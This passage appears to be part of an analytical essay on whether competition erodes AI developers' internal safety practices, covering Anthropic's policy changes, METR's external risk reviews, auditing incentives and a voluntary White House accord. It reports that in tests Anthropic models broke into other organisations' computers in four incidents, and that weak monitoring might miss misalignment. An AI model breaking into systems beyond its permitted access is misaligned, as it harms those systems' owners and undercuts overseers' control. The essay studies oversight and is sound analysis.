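Competition may be only part of the explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the old policy had not produced agreement about how much risk particular models posed. A developer can't easily keep a promise to stop at a certain level of danger if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. The new version is also stricter in some respects, since it provides for regular risk reports and external review.

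The history of the policy also shows that a written framework can spread more easily than a commitment. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks before the states required them, but even Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. Greenhill and colleagues found something similar in labour rights, where customers' influence was clearer in laws than in practice.

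In November Anthropic moved the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz reports that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models.

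The six-week delay does not fit the prediction for internal practices, because no customer could see it and apparently no law required it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also had a selfish reason for part of the delay, because its model weights are among its most valuable property. Similarly, Responsible Care had better results on accidents, which are very expensive for chemical companies, than on pollution. A delay would be better evidence against the prediction if it protected only outsiders, or if Anthropic kept extending it while its rivals moved ahead.

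### What outside reviewers could establish

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

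METR based this October review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but not whether the evidence was complete. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but METR published it without redactions.

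METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore make a process standard harder to verify as well as more expensive to keep.

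In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

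Preparing for outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. Its search of about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour had found three incidents in which a model broke into other organisations' computers during a test. While gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them, but found nothing else as serious. No outside auditor could read that many records by hand, so the check depends partly on the company's own model.

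In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It still chooses its evaluators, and auditors in Gujarat were lenient partly because the firms they audited chose them. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic suggests that it has not been lenient, but another developer could choose a more accommodating reviewer.

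### Competition for staff

Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but says Anthropic was founded to make companies compete on safety. In the sequel, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

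Researchers' influence over AI developers is a serious objection to the prediction that internal safety practices will stay local or weaken. Leading AI researchers are scarce, can judge a developer's methods, and may refuse to work for one they consider reckless. They could therefore put pressure on developers over practices that customers never see. In the steel industry, by contrast, buyers don't know how a furnace runs, and workers rarely choose an employer for its clean air.

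However, the evidence comes from an interested party. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI while encouraging them to be safer. If practices spread through recruitment, they should spread fastest among companies that compete for the same researchers. Records of why candidates declined job offers would test this better than a chief executive's recollections.

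Other developers have taken some steps too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a METR pilot in February and March 2026 that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Taking part in a pilot is probably a small burden compared with delaying a model. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Slowing training was a bigger sacrifice, but the incidents had embarrassed the companies, so they had their own reasons to act.

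Anthropic accounts for most of these events, and it is unusual because influencing its rivals is part of its stated purpose. The events also cover only ten months, in which the models, the politics and the public mood all changed quickly. The events of February alone would suggest a race to the bottom, while those of November would suggest the opposite. These cases are too few to show whether competition usually weakens internal safety practices, or which mechanism is responsible when it does.

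### A common floor by agreement

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Amodei, the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to his proposal to give evaluators employee-like access.

This resembles the "race to Brussels", in which companies that fear being undercut accept a rule that also covers their rivals. But the accord is voluntary, so it is closer to Responsible Care than to a European directive.

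The agreement also leaves out important competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The American signatories could therefore still object that strict controls would make them lose their lead.

The pledge's effect will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish unwelcome findings. If each company can hire the auditor it likes and replace one that criticises it, the signatories could all keep their pledge without changing much about how they work.
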